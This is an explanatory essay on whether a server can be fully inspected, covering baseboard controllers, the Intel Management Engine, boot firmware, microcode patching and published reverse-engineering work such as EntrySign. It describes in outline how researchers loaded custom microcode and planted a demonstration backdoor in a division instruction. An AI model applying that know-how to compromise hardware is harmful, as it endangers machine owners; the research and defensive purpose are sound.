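# Can a modern computer be fully inspected? The scale and opacity of hardware, microcode and firmware

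## What runs in a computer beneath the operating system?

A computing stack consists of all the layers that determine what a computer does, from the transistors at the bottom to the applications at the top. Most people deal only with the applications and the operating system that runs them, such as Windows or Linux. Other programs run beneath the operating system, in the main processor, in the chips around it, and in components that seem to be plain hardware, such as a network card or a disk. Most of these programs are firmware, which is software stored in a device to run that device, usually supplied by its maker. Owners typically receive firmware as a binary blob, which is machine code without source code or documentation.

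A good deal of software runs beneath the operating system. *Putting out the hardware dumpster fire* (Fiedler, Schwyn et al., 2023) reports that a phone or a datacentre server contains hundreds of processing cores of various designs, most of them invisible to Linux or whatever other system the applications run on. Whether a person, or an AI far better at analysis, could examine all of this software depends first on what the programs are, who controls them and what they can access. The order in which a machine starts up gives a workable way to survey them.

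### From mains power to the operating system

When someone plugs in an ordinary rack server with two Intel Xeon processors from a generation before Xeon 6, the main processors stay off. An auxiliary supply powers the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard that lets an administrator control the server remotely. The BMC takes about two minutes to start on one manufacturer's machines, according to Stratus' *Standby Power*. Moore's *Lights Out* describes it as a separate machine with its own processor, memory and flash storage, usually its own Linux, and either its own network port or a share of the server's. It runs for as long as the cable is plugged in. One login gives control over the server's power, its keyboard and screen, and the disk image it boots from. HPE's iLO 4 BMC can also read and write a 16-megabyte window of the server's main memory, and the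 operating system cannot detect this.

The server's maker supplies the BMC's firmware, often based on code from a specialist company such as AMI. Owners can frequently read it. Moore used stock tools to unpack a complete file system from the firmware of 33 out of 40 vendors of management devices. Replacing the firmware is harder, because OpenBMC, an open-source alternative, works only on boards that someone has adapted it for.

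The next component is the chipset, which connects the main processors to most other devices. Intel calls it the Platform Controller Hub (PCH). It contains another computer, the Management Engine (ME, called CSME in later versions). On servers, the engine runs a variant of its software called Server Platform Services (Skochinsky and Corna, *Intel ME*). *Intel® Converged Security and Management Engine (Intel® CSME) Security* (Gehler, Hasarfaty and colleagues, 2022) is the manufacturer's most detailed description of the engine, but it covers client versions, so some details may not apply to servers. The engine has a private memory and a 32-bit processor derived from the Intel 486. It first runs the boot ROM, code that is fixed in the chip at manufacture and cannot be changed afterwards. The ROM loads the engine's main firmware from a flash chip on the motherboard, verifies Intel's digital signature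 on it and starts it. The firmware then configures clocks and loads code into smaller controllers, including the one for power management.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much of the computer the engine can reach. *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode* (2017), by researchers at the security company Positive Technologies, infers that the engine has access to almost all data on the computer, because nearly all traffic between the processor and external devices passes through the PCH, which contains the engine. Skochinsky and Corna are more cautious. They say the engine can read and write main memory by direct memory access (DMA), which bypasses the main processor, but that the hardware blocks some sensitive regions and the engine probably needs help from software on the main processor to reach other devices. pbx.sh also lists access to Ethernet, in a talk on an ME version that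 covers a server chipset as well. Intel writes the engine's firmware. An owner can copy it from the flash chip with an inexpensive hardware programmer but cannot replace it with their own, because the engine runs only code that Intel has signed.

This step differs in newer machines. ServeTheHome's *Supermicro SYS-222H-TN Review 2U Intel Xeon 6 Server* shows a two-socket board with no PCH. Input and output go directly into the processors, and the BMC and a small programmable chip handle some of the slower connections. ServeTheHome compares this arrangement to AMD's and Ampere's.

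The main processors used to start with the boot firmware once the BMC or the chipset released them from reset. According to the technical notes in *Bootguard*, the engine now first has the processor's microcode validate and run a module from Intel. Microcode is the low-level program inside a processor that carries out its more complex instructions. The chip leaves the factory with one version, and Intel issues patches, which the machine has to load again at every start, from the flash chip or later through the operating system. Every program depends on the processor's instructions, so microcode could in principle alter any program's results. Intel encrypts and signs the patches, so an owner can have the file but can't read it or write another.

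The boot firmware runs next, and on current servers it follows the UEFI (Unified Extensible Firmware Interface) standard. It sets up the hardware, finds the disk and loads a small program, the bootloader, which then loads the operating system. The firmware controls the entire machine at this stage, and part of it remains active afterwards in system management mode, a processor mode that the operating system cannot access. Intel's *Below-the-OS Security* explains that on client computers this part controls writing to the flash chip that holds the boot firmware.

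UEFI firmware comes from the server's maker and usually includes code from an independent firmware company and binaries from Intel. The owner can read it off the flash chip, but whether he can replace it depends on a feature called Boot Guard. To enable it, the maker burns a fingerprint of its signing key into one-time fuses. An Intel module then checks the beginning of the boot firmware against that key at every start; checking all of it would take too long, according to the guide *Intel® Boot Guard*. Frazelle writes in *Securing the Boot Process* that nobody can disable the feature once the maker has enabled it, and that open-source boot firmware will not start on such a machine. Even where the maker allows replacement, the new firmware is only partly open. The Xeon 6 version of coreboot, an open-source firmware project, needs several Intel binaries, including the one that initialises the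 silicon, and builders must get them from Intel through a business contact.

Device firmware has no single place in this order, since many devices start their own programs as soon as they have power. Frazelle lists network cards, solid-state and hard disks, graphics processors and even fans among the devices with firmware. A disk's firmware handles every byte the disk stores, and a network card's firmware handles every packet. Many such devices can also use DMA to reach main memory. Each device's maker writes its firmware and seldom publishes the source code. Owners can do little with the firmware except install the maker's updates.

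The operating system loads last. If it is Linux, the owner can read the source code and build their own version, which makes it the most open layer on the machine. But the main processor may already have run other programs from a disk. Moore reports that on Dell servers, the BMC presents virtual disks at startup and the processor runs what is on them before any operating system loads.

The circuits themselves are also a layer, but they do not appear in the boot order because they are never loaded. Everything above them depends on the chips doing what their makers say. The maker has the netlist, which lists a chip's logic gates and the wires between them, but the buyer receives only a sealed package.

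### Three kinds of opacity

An outsider who tries to read these layers faces three obstacles. The first is that a boot ROM is part of the chip, and if the maker has provided no way to read it out, no copy exists outside the company. The second is that the engine's private memory cannot be probed through the chipset's external interfaces, according to Gehler and colleagues. The third is that Intel compresses part of the engine's firmware and has put the dictionary for expanding it into the hardware of the flash controller, so even a perfect copy of the flash chip is not enough to read those parts.

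Other contents can be extracted but are encrypted, such as microcode patches and the secret keys that Intel burns into the fuses of every chipset to protect the engine's data. Intel encrypts these keys before they reach the factory so that, as Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed* explains, anyone who extracts the fuse contents from a working chip still cannot use them without a further key. But according to Gehler and colleagues, one hardware key serves a whole family of chipsets, so anyone who recovers it removes this protection from all of them.

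The remainder is readable but undocumented. An outsider has the machine code and must reverse engineer it, working out what it does without the maker's design documents. The usual method is decompilation, which turns machine code back into something like readable source code. Even getting to that point can be laborious. HPE's BMC firmware is a single 24-megabyte image without a file system, and when Moore loaded it into a standard analysis program, the program identified about 672 functions that did not exist. He had to reconstruct the layout from a table inside the file before the analysis worked.

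Skochinsky and Corna nevertheless object to the common claim that nobody can audit the Management Engine because it is closed source. They think the binary is better to audit than the source code, because it shows what the hardware executes, whereas source code shows what the programmers believed it would execute and can contain misleading comments. They concede that auditing the binary takes a lot of time. More analysts, or better ones, can reduce that time, but no analyst can audit contents that nobody can extract.

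### What full inspection means

Fully inspecting a computer means obtaining, understanding and checking every layer. Obtaining a layer means having its contents, understanding it means being able to explain its behaviour, and checking it means testing whether it has a stated property. Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next.

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the Management Engine ever writes to main memory without a request from the operating system. She can read its firmware, apart from the boot ROM, off the flash chip. With older versions she may get no further, because they ran on a processor whose instruction set (the list of commands a processor accepts and what each is documented to do) was unfamiliar to most analysts, as the Positive Technologies researchers remarked in 2017. Newer versions use the same family of instructions as an ordinary PC, so she may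 well be able to explain every module, including the one that copies data into main memory. To find out whether the engine writes unasked, she would still have to check every way a command, even a malformed one, can reach that module. Whether the engine also reads main memory unasked would need a separate check.

### A machine offered as proof

People who inspect their own computers can stop when they are satisfied. The inspection must be more thorough when the owner has to prove what the machine will do to someone who does not trust the owner. A hosting company might want to prove that it keeps no copy of its customers' data, or a government might want to prove that a certain computer runs only the programs listed in an agreement. The proof is only as strong as the inspection of the least examined layer that can change what the machine does. If inspectors check the applications, the operating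 system and the boot firmware line by line but leave out the baseboard management controller (BMC), whoever controls the BMC can still start the server from a different disk image.

Existing techniques partly address this problem. Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records a fingerprint of each program during startup and can sign the record for a third party. This procedure, called attestation, can establish which code is running. But Frazelle argues that the recipient must still judge whether that code deserves trust, and that this is impossible for proprietary firmware. The VPN company Mullvad proposes going further by having the owner enter every firmware and operating-system image in a public log, so that outsiders can rebuild each image from its source code and check that the two match. This works only for programs whose source is public, so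 it does not cover the binary blobs.

Deciding which components "can change the outcome" also takes work. A system's trusted computing base consists of the parts that must all behave correctly for a security claim to hold, and even a component as minor as a power supply may belong to it. Moore describes a management bus that connects the BMC with the power supply, the network card and the graphics processor. The BMC processes any description that a component sends of itself over this bus, and the component needs no credential other than its connection. Leaving a component out of the trusted computing base therefore requires evidence, which has to come from inspecting either the component or everything that processes what it sends.

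The inspectors also cannot rely on the information a layer reports about its own contents. The BMC reports its own firmware version, and iLOBleed, a malicious program found on HPE controllers in 2021, exploited this by simulating a firmware upgrade while it stayed in place. The inspectors would have to read the flash chip directly, with their own equipment. They may be unable to read a boot ROM this way without opening the chip.

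## How much is there to inspect?

The lowest layer of the computing stack is the easiest to measure because chip makers advertise transistor counts. NVIDIA gives 336 billion transistors for Rubin, its 2026 accelerator (a processor built for AI calculations), up from 208 billion for the previous model, Blackwell. AMD (2026) gives 320 billion for its competing MI455X. Server processors have fewer. Digital Citizen's *AMD EPYC Venice Launches With Up to 256 Zen 6 Cores* lists 203 billion for the largest model of Venice, AMD's 2026 server processor. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils six next-gen Rubin chips for AI supercomputers* reports 227 billion for NVIDIA's Vera, citing the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

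Someone who looked at one transistor a second would need about 6,600 years for Blackwell and about 10,600 for Rubin. That rules out inspection by eye, but a program that processed a million transistors a second would get through Rubin in four days. These figures also count every transistor as something new to learn, although most are copies.

### Copies and shared code

Memory is the clearest case of repeated circuitry. NVIDIA counts 220 trillion transistors in a rack of 72 Rubin accelerators, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). The accelerators account for about 24 trillion. Each one also has up to 288 gigabytes of attached memory, which normally uses one transistor per bit, so the memory for all 72 would add about 166 trillion. Roughly three-quarters of the rack's transistors are therefore probably in copies of the same tiny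 circuit.

Processors also contain memory, called cache. The largest Venice has a gigabyte of it at one level alone, according to StorageReview. Cache normally takes six transistors per bit, so that gigabyte needs about 52 billion, or a quarter of the chip's transistors. The share varies a lot between designs, and NVIDIA's published cache sizes for Vera give only about 17 billion, or 7%.

Much of the remainder consists of identical cores. Wccftech describes the 256-core Venice as eight chips of 32 cores each, plus two chips for input and output and some smaller ones with management controllers. Even if every transistor on Venice belonged to a core or its cache, one core with its share of the cache would have only about 800 million. According to NVIDIA, Rubin has 224 copies of its basic computing unit, so each copy has at most 1.5 billion transistors. These are still large designs, and inspecting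 800 million transistors at one a second would take 25 years.

Repetition makes a chip easier to understand, but it helps less with the other stages of inspection. An analyst who can explain one Venice core knows what all 256 are supposed to do. A claim about a particular chip also needs evidence that the 256 copies match, since somebody could have altered just one. Getting that evidence means imaging the silicon or finding some other test. A program can compare the copies without information about the circuit's purpose, which makes this work simpler, but it has to check all 256.

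Software totals shrink in a similar way. The technology writer sk ran four counting tools on a June 2026 test version of the Linux kernel for *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*. A raw count of every line in every file came to 43.2 million. Two of the tools agreed on about 42.6 million lines, of which 32.4 million contain code and the rest are comments or blank.

No single machine runs all of this code. Leemhuis reports in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* that more than half of the kernel consists of drivers. A driver does nothing unless the matching hardware is present. The driver for AMD graphics chips has 6.35 million lines, though sk notes that its files of register definitions are mostly generated data. An inspector of a server without AMD graphics can skip that driver once she has established that it cannot load.

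Line counts do not work for binary blobs, so we have to use file size instead. Moore collected 374 firmware files for management devices from 40 vendors, totaling 61 gigabytes and averaging about 160 megabytes each. HPE's 24-megabyte image is small by comparison. On Intel machines with a separate chipset, the boot firmware and the Management Engine's firmware share a flash chip, so their combined size cannot exceed its capacity. For a server, 64 megabytes is a reasonable assumption for that capacity, although compressed contents are larger once unpacked.

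The number of processors depends on what counts as one. A server with two main processors, a BMC, a Management Engine, a power-management controller, two network cards and eight solid-state disks has at least 15 components that run their own software, not counting the power supplies and fans. Many of these components contain several cores, which is how Fiedler and colleagues arrive at hundreds of processors. At the extreme, a card such as NVIDIA's BlueField-4, which handles a server's network traffic and security, has a 64-core processor of its own, according to NVIDIA.

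The fifteen components can share code. Moore lists Dell, Supermicro, NVIDIA and H3C among the companies that build on OpenBMC. An ordinary application can consist mostly of reused code. Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* reports that the client program of Slack, a workplace chat service, contains more than 500,000 functions, most of them from third-party libraries. An analyst who recognises a library can compare it with the published source instead of reverse engineering it, but still has to find out which version the vendor used and whether the vendor changed it.

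### The cost of one reading

Providers of language models charge by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. A line of kernel code is about ten tokens, which is consistent with sk's figures of 1.6 gigabytes for the whole source, or about 37 characters a line. The kernel's 40 million lines are therefore about 400 million tokens. At $4 per million input tokens, the list price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, having the model read the kernel once costs about $1,600.

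A similar estimate for firmware requires rougher assumptions. If a 64-megabyte flash chip held only machine code, with four bytes per instruction and ten tokens to write each instruction out, reading it once would take 160 million tokens and cost $640. These estimates exclude the model's output, which costs more per token.

The volume of text therefore no longer prevents anyone from inspecting software. Real projects use far more tokens than a single reading requires, but reading is a small part of the total. Moore used 38 billion tokens in one month of work on management devices. Unpacking and analysis took 1.9 billion (5%), which would cost about $7,600 at the same price. Reproducing the results and running firmware in emulators took 14%, and measurement at scale took half.

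Reading the kernel once is also a weak form of inspection. No current model can take in 400 million tokens at once, so it has to read the kernel in pieces, and some faults are visible only to a reader who sees two distant pieces together. If each piece has a million tokens, there are 400 pieces and 79,800 possible pairs. Reading every pair would take about 160 billion tokens and cost roughly $640,000. A government could easily pay that, and a careful inspector would skip most pairs because their code never interacts. But checking for faults that involve three or more pieces would raise the cost again, and at some point the inspector has to choose what to read together, which requires some understanding of the code.

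### From reading to certainty

An inspector who has read everything may still have missed something. Suppose a machine has *n* parts, and the inspector wrongly passes each part with probability *e*, meaning that the part has a fault and she overlooks it. If these errors are independent of one another, the chance that she makes no wrong pass anywhere is

(1 − *e*)^*n*

If an inspector checks a million parts (*n*) and has a one-in-a-million chance (*e*) of wrongly passing each one, the chance of making no wrong passes is about 37%. The expected number of wrong passes is *n* times *e*, or one. To be 99% sure of making none, the inspector would need to reduce *e* to about one in a hundred million.

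That is less hopeless than it sounds, because *e* is the product of two rates. If one part in a thousand has a fault and the inspector misses one fault in a thousand, *e* is one in a million. Better manufacturing and better inspection both lower *e*.

If the concern is a single fault that somebody has planted, the chance of finding it is coverage (the share of the system that the inspection reaches) multiplied by recall (the share of the faults there that it finds). For a given coverage and recall, the number of parts does not affect this chance. An inspection that reaches 90% of a system and finds 80% of the faults in what it reaches has a 72% chance of finding the planted one.

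Suppose an inspector can examine the whole machine and has a 99.9% chance of finding any given fault. She will almost certainly find a single planted backdoor, but if the machine also has a thousand ordinary faults, her chance of finding all of them is about 37%. She can therefore be a serious obstacle to a saboteur but still be unable to certify that the machine has no faults. This is a problem for a security claim, because an attacker who planted nothing can exploit an accidental fault that she missed.

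Repeating the inspection improves recall. If two independent readings each find 80% of the faults, together they find 96%, and the chance of detection in the earlier example rises from 72% to 86%. Further readings can never raise it above 90%, because the inspectors cannot inspect a tenth of the system.

Coverage figures can also mislead. The kernel's source takes up 1.6 gigabytes and the flash chip in the example holds 64 megabytes, so an inspection that read the entire kernel and none of the flash chip could claim 96% coverage by volume. A saboteur who knew this would use the flash chip, and the inspection would have no chance of detecting the sabotage. Multiplying coverage by recall gives the chance of detection only if the fault's location is independent of what the inspectors can reach, which may be true of accidental faults but is a poor assumption about sabotage.

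It is also doubtful that the errors are independent. Moore found the same check missing from the management software of three vendors, each with its own code. An inspector who does not think of that check will overlook its absence in all three. Correlated errors like these affect the two calculations differently.

If the million parts are instead a thousand distinct designs with a thousand copies each, the inspector can judge each design once, after confirming that the copies match. She then makes only a thousand judgements, and her chance of making no wrong pass rises from 37% to 99.9%, but one mistake now lets through a thousand faulty parts. When readings are repeated, shared errors only do harm. If the second reader has the same blind spots as the first, two readings still find about 80% of the faults, and ten would do little better. This is a reason to use inspectors who work differently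 from each other, which two runs of the same AI model may not do.

### What each update costs

All these figures apply to one version of the software, which will soon be replaced. BayLibre, a company that contributes to the kernel, reports that Linux 7.2 came out on 16 August 2026 with 16,418 changes from 2,652 developers. The development cycle lasted nine weeks (OMG! Ubuntu, 2026), so the kernel received about 260 changes a day. It had already grown by about 563,000 lines between the final version of Linux 7.1 and the test version that sk measured.

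The kernel's growth understates how much new code there is to read, because developers also rewrite existing lines. *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) reports that one developer's 58,000 changed lines made up 7.8% of the lines changed in an earlier release, which implies a total of about 745,000. A model could read those for about $30. Rereading the entire kernel at every release, nearly six times a year, would cost a little over $9,000 a year.

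The $30 version is enough only if a change affects nothing outside itself. A new line can alter what thousands of old lines do, so the inspector has to trace everything that depends on it, and the cost lies between the two figures or above both. Errors also accumulate. At the pace of Linux 7.2, the kernel takes in about 95,000 changes a year. An inspector who wrongly passes one change in a million would have about a 9% chance each year of letting at least one bad change through.

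The kernel's own developers do not check every change to that standard. In the release that Corbet analysed, 56% of the changes had a tag showing that somebody had reviewed them, and 10% had one for testing. Other changes may have had a review that nobody recorded. AI also makes changes easier to write, as well as to read. OMG! Ubuntu reports that about 5% of the changes in Linux 7.2 have a tag for AI assistance. An owner can avoid most of these changes by staying on one version of the kernel and accepting only repairs, though each repair still needs inspection.

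Firmware changes less often, but the changes are harder to isolate. Intel issues microcode patches several times a year, but an outsider who compares two encrypted patches learns almost nothing about how they differ. Unencrypted firmware is easier to compare, because a program such as BinDiff can match the functions in two binaries by their structure, and analysts can then concentrate on the functions that differ. A structural match is only a guide, since two functions can look alike and behave differently.

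Old versions also stay in use. Moore lists the firmware on 694 HPE management controllers whose owners had never changed the factory password. The most common version ran on 269 of them, and the rest ran at least seven other versions. These machines were probably not the best maintained, but an operator with a fleet like this would have to inspect every version in use or first move all the machines to one version.

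## How far have outsiders read processor microcode?

Microcode is one of the smallest programs in a computer. Outsiders have copied all of it from Intel's low-power Goldmont core, which has room for about 24,000 elementary steps. At ten tokens a step and $4 per million tokens, a language model could read the whole program for about a dollar. But few people have read any microcode, because there is normally no way to copy it out of a processor and manufacturers usually encrypt the patches.

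### ROM, patches and match registers

A processor translates every instruction in a program into one or more micro-operations, the simpler steps that its circuits can carry out. Fixed circuits translate the common instructions. For the others, the processor runs a routine stored in microcode, which spares the designers from building all the control logic out of gates (*Notes on the Pentium's microcode circuitry*, 2025). Two examples on Intel processors are `cpuid`, which reports details of the processor, and `wrmsr`, which changes its internal settings (Borrello, Easdon and colleagues, *CustomProcessingUnit*, 2023). Some instructions need more than 50 micro-operations. *Inside the AMD Microcode ROM* (Kollenda, Koppe and colleagues, 2018) reports that microcode also helps with error handling, power management and SGX, an Intel feature that shields a program's data from the operating system.

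Even a complete reading of the microcode would not account for everything the processor does. On AMD's K8 processors, for example, the ordinary instruction for returning from a subroutine never passes through microcode.

The routines are in a read-only memory (ROM) on the chip, in groups of three micro-operations called triads. Each triad has a sequence word, which gives the next triad to run. Nobody can change the ROM after manufacture, so the chip also has a small writable memory for patches, which loses its contents when the power goes off. A patch fills this memory and sets the match registers, which hold ROM addresses. When the processor reaches one of those addresses, it jumps to the patch memory and runs the new triads instead. Kollenda, Koppe and colleagues (2018), in *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses*, and Borrello's team give the sizes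 for two designs:

| | AMD K8 | Intel Goldmont |
|---|---|---|
| Triads in ROM | 3,840 | 7,936 |
| Micro-operations in ROM | 11,520 | 23,808 |
| Triads in patch memory | 32 | 128 |
| Match registers | 8 | 64 |

A patch can therefore replace only a small part of the microcode, but that is enough to change an instruction completely. Borrello and colleagues patched `rdrand`, an instruction that supplies random numbers, so that it always returned the text "Hello World!". A program that used the patched instruction to make an encryption key would have made the same key every time.

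Manufacturers sign their patches to prevent outsiders from making such changes. They also encrypt the patches, because a signature doesn't stop anyone from reading them. Encryption protects trade secrets and makes it harder to search the microcode for weaknesses.

Encryption mainly prevents outsiders from obtaining microcode, while signing makes it harder for them to understand what they have obtained. The makers do not document their micro-operations, and the most direct way to find out what one does is to run it on a real chip and observe the result. To do that, an inspector needs the chip to accept their own patch, which signing is meant to prevent.

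### Guessing an unknown instruction set

AMD's K8 and K10 processors, sold between 2003 and 2013, accepted microcode patches without a cryptographic signature. In 2017 Philipp Koppe and others at Ruhr University Bochum used this to load their own patches. At first they did not know how to write one. A micro-operation on these chips is 64 bits long, and the best public guide to its format was an AMD patent that differed from the real chips in almost every detail.

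The team first found which ROM addresses each instruction used. They redirected one address at a time to a micro-operation that always crashed the machine, ran the instruction and noted whether it crashed. Then they loaded random bits as microcode. Hackaday (2017) reports that almost every attempt crashed the machine and the rest had no visible effect until, after a week, one performed an exclusive-or, a basic logical operation.

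Random guessing alone could not have revealed the whole format. Each test machine managed about 190 trials a minute when nothing crashed, and at that rate one machine would need about 180 billion years to try every 64-bit pattern. The team instead changed individual bits and grouped those that had similar effects, such as choosing a register (a small storage cell inside the processor). They then tried every value of each group. Each group had fewer than ten bits, so it had at most 512 possible values.

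The researchers eventually learned to write working patches, but they understood only about 40% of the micro-operations in AMD's own patches. Much of the rest affected parts of the processor that their experiments could not observe. They did not check AMD's microcode for unwanted functions, but they showed that such functions were possible by writing a patch that hid one in the division instruction, where a web page could activate it.

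### The AMD ROM under the microscope

The Bochum team also took a processor apart to read its ROM. They chose a Sempron 3100+ from 2004 because it had the largest circuit features in its family. They dissolved the package in acid, then polished and etched the chip layer by layer until they reached the ROM at the seventh. Its details were too small for an optical microscope, so they photographed it with an electron microscope. Each bit appears as a metal contact on the left or right side of a cell, and image-processing software turned the photographs into ones and zeros.

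They now had the contents of the ROM but not the addresses that the microcode uses. A triad's address differs from its position on the chip, so they could not tell which triads belonged to which instruction. Tracing the wiring through several layers was impractical, and they could get only two usable pairs of position and address from AMD's patches.

In 2018 Kollenda and colleagues found more pairs by comparing behaviour. They ran the triads one at a time on a real processor, by address, and recorded how the registers changed. They also ran the triads from the photographs, with the same inputs, in an emulator they wrote to imitate the processor. When two results matched, the position in the photographs probably corresponded to the address on the processor. They obtained 54 pairs this way and deduced the rule that connects positions with addresses, except for the last 256 triads, which they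 had to work out by hand.

After that, the team could look up an instruction and read its routine. The routine for `wrmsr` begins with many comparisons against the register that holds the number of the setting to change, as the documentation would suggest. Such matches suggest that the team read the bits correctly, but they say they cannot guarantee it, and AMD did not reply to their inquiry.

The photographs also had gaps, because dust and other irregularities made some sections unreadable. The hidden function in the division instruction had to fit into 32 triads, less than 1% of the ROM, so an inspector could read more than 99% of the ROM and still miss a backdoor. Photographing a second chip of the same model would probably fill most of the gaps, since dust rarely lands in the same place twice. It would not help with other models, because the team had found that ROM contents vary between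 models.

### Goldmont and the patch loader

Intel has signed its patches since 1995, so the Bochum method would not have worked on its newer processors. Mark Ermolov, Maxim Goryachy and Dmitry Sklyarov instead reached Goldmont's microcode through a flaw in the Management Engine, which Intel has since fixed. The flaw let them switch the processor into a debugging mode reserved for Intel. Borrello and colleagues credit them with copying the ROM and the patch memory and working out the format of the micro-operations, partly with the help of leaked Intel lists. They copied the contents electronically, so dust was not a problem. They also found two undocumented instructions that can read and write the processor's internal memories, but only in the debugging mode.

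The same route did not work on Intel's mainstream processors. Goldmont is part of a system-on-chip in which the engine and the main cores share one debugging lock. On Skylake and Kaby Lake, two designs for ordinary PCs, the flaw unlocks the engine but not the main cores.

Borrello and colleagues built their tools on this work. To decompile the microcode, they defined the effects of 8,350 micro-operations in Ghidra, a widely used reverse-engineering program. The decompiled code still takes effort to follow, because Intel's microcode saves space by sharing fragments between routines and doesn't distinguish calling a routine from jumping into the middle of one.

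Their tracing tool records what an instruction does when it runs. It redirects one ROM address to a small patch that records the time, removes itself and lets the instruction continue. The tool repeats this for every address in the ROM, then sorts the times to find the order of the steps. The method works only if the instruction takes the same path on every run.

The team used both tools on the patch-loading routine, which Intel had never documented. A successful load would have overwritten their tracing code, so they traced a damaged patch that failed at the signature check. The processor copies the patch into a private memory area, confirms that the public key supplied with it is Intel's, and derives a decryption key from a number in the patch and a secret in the microcode. Then it decrypts the patch and checks the signature.

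Borrello and colleagues also tested whether anyone could read or alter a patch while it was loading. They extracted parts of a decrypted patch but never a whole one, and they could not make the processor accept an altered patch. The cipher, RC4, has known weaknesses, but Intel's routine discards the start of the cipher's output, where they are worst. The remaining attacks need more than a million encrypted samples, and a well-known collection had only 453 Intel patches. In this case outsiders took a microcode routine through all three stages, obtaining it, understanding it and checking it against a stated property. But it was one routine on one low-power design, and the researchers expect, but have not shown, that many of their findings also apply to other Intel processors.

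The routine also showed that a patch on Goldmont is a list of commands that fill the patch memory with replacement triads, set the match registers or reconfigure other components. On some processors, Intel's patches also include a program called XuCode, which implements complicated instructions, especially those of SGX. Intel describes XuCode as a variant of ordinary 64-bit code that runs from a protected region of main memory. The size of the patch memory therefore does not limit how much code a patch can install, and an inspector who cannot decrypt the patch cannot read the XuCode in it.

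### EntrySign opens AMD's Zen processors

AMD introduced strong protection for its patches in 2011, and its Zen processors, which first went on sale in 2017, remained largely closed to outsiders until 2025. That year, researchers at Google published EntrySign, a flaw in how Zen processors check signatures. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes their explanation that AMD's check relied on a function that is safe for this purpose only while its key stays secret, even though every processor has to contain the key. The key in an old Zen 1 processor was an example printed in a public standard, and AMD kept using it until at least Zen 4.

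Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability* reports that AMD first listed Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected and later added Zen 5, including the server models. According to *EntrySign*, the summary of a talk on the discovery, outsiders had never before had easy access of this kind to modern high-performance processors.

Researchers could now run their own microcode on these processors, but they still had to work out what AMD's microcode did. *Zen 1 through Zen 4 are now open to inserting any microcode*, a repost of Google's announcement, describes tools that could turn only some of the bits into readable micro-operations.

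Benjamin Kollenda, from the Bochum work, combined the new access with the old microscope method. In December 2025 he presented a reading of the ROM from a Zen 1 processor (Kollenda, *The Angry Path to Zen*, 2025). The ROM was still readable even though Zen 1 was made on a 14-nanometre process, compared with 130 nanometres for the Sempron. Kollenda could follow the order in which routines run and analyse some algorithms, including the one that decrypts patches, but he reports that much remains unexplained. His tools support Zen 1 and Zen 2, with limited support for later generations.

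Less is known about Zen 5. Area41's *Toward Verifiable Microcode* (2026), a conference presentation, reconstructs the layout of Zen 5 patches from the public Linux source code and comparisons between many patches, separating the descriptive data, signature material, redirection settings and code. Some of the code is encrypted. Statistical profiles suggest what kinds of operations the code might contain and where it might branch, but the presentation does not explain what the patches do. It offers these results as a basis for later work on decryption and on classifying the instructions.

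### Fixes and the processors nobody has read

AMD's fix for EntrySign blocks researchers as well as attackers. Google reported the flaw in September 2024, AMD sent its customers a fix in December, and Google released its tools the following March. A complete fix requires new boot firmware from the computer's maker, according to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026). Since version 6.14, Linux has also checked AMD patches against known fingerprints before loading them. Kollenda relies on machines that still lack the fix.

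An unrepaired machine is still useful for research because it has the same ROM as a repaired machine with the same processor. The two run different patches, so an inspector who studies the unrepaired machine still has to examine the latest patch separately.

Every reading described here depended on weak or faulty protection, physical readout, or both. An inspector cannot count on the manufacturer making a mistake. Physical readout is more dependable, but it destroys the chip, so nobody can read a chip this way and then use it. On Goldmont, the secret that protects the patches is part of the microcode, so anyone who reads the ROM can also decrypt patches that use that secret. If newer processors have a similar design, reading one chip could expose the patches for its whole family. Google's researchers similarly wrote of AMD's shared key that it is "a safe assumption that such a key will not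 remain secret forever".

Outsiders may not manage to read a processor's microcode while the processor is still in common use. The first K8 processors came out in 2003, and the Bochum team could not look up individual instructions in the ROM until 2018. Zen 1 took eight years. EntrySign reached Zen 5 within a year of its launch, but it let outsiders run their own microcode on the processor well before they could explain AMD's.

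Outsiders have therefore not publicly read the microcode of most current processors. Borrello and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers had publicly unlocked only Goldmont and its successor, Goldmont Plus. That left out all of Intel's Core and Xeon processors of the time, and nobody seems to have published a reading of later ones such as Xeon 6. For AMD, Kollenda reports a ROM readout only for Zen 1. Ubuntu does not list Zen 6, the design in AMD's 2026 Venice server processors, among the generations affected by EntrySign. A new Intel or AMD server bought in 2026 will almost certainly run microcode that no independent researcher has read in full.

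The companies that distribute the patches may know little more than the buyer. Red Hat, which supplies a version of Linux to businesses, acknowledges in *CVE-2024-36347* that it has "very limited to no visibility and control" over such binary blobs and depends on the manufacturers to tell it what has changed.

Intel and AMD could remove much of the difficulty by giving inspectors the source code and documentation. Kollenda and colleagues say that official specifications could confirm whether their interpretation is correct. But publishing microcode might also help attackers find flaws. Borrello and colleagues decided that the benefits of releasing their tools outweighed this risk, partly because people had unlocked so few kinds of processor. A manufacturer would have to weigh the same risk for processors in millions of machines, although it could let selected inspectors read the code without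 publishing it.

Those inspectors would still need evidence that the ROM in the chip matches the code they received. They could read the ROM of a sample chip and compare the bits, which is much less work than figuring out what unknown bits mean.

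## How far has the Intel Management Engine been reverse engineered?

The Management Engine's code is far larger than a processor's microcode, but most of it is easier to get because an owner can copy it from the flash chip. Sklyarov's *Intel ME: The Way of the Static Analysis* (2017) mentions only one encrypted module, which protects copyrighted video, and gives a total of about 4 megabytes of code for a full edition of version 11. On the assumptions used earlier for a flash chip, a language model could read that code once for about $40. Researchers needed years, mostly because they first had to unpack the code, reach the parts that are not on the flash chip, and find a way to test their conclusions on a running engine.

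### Why nobody can simply remove it

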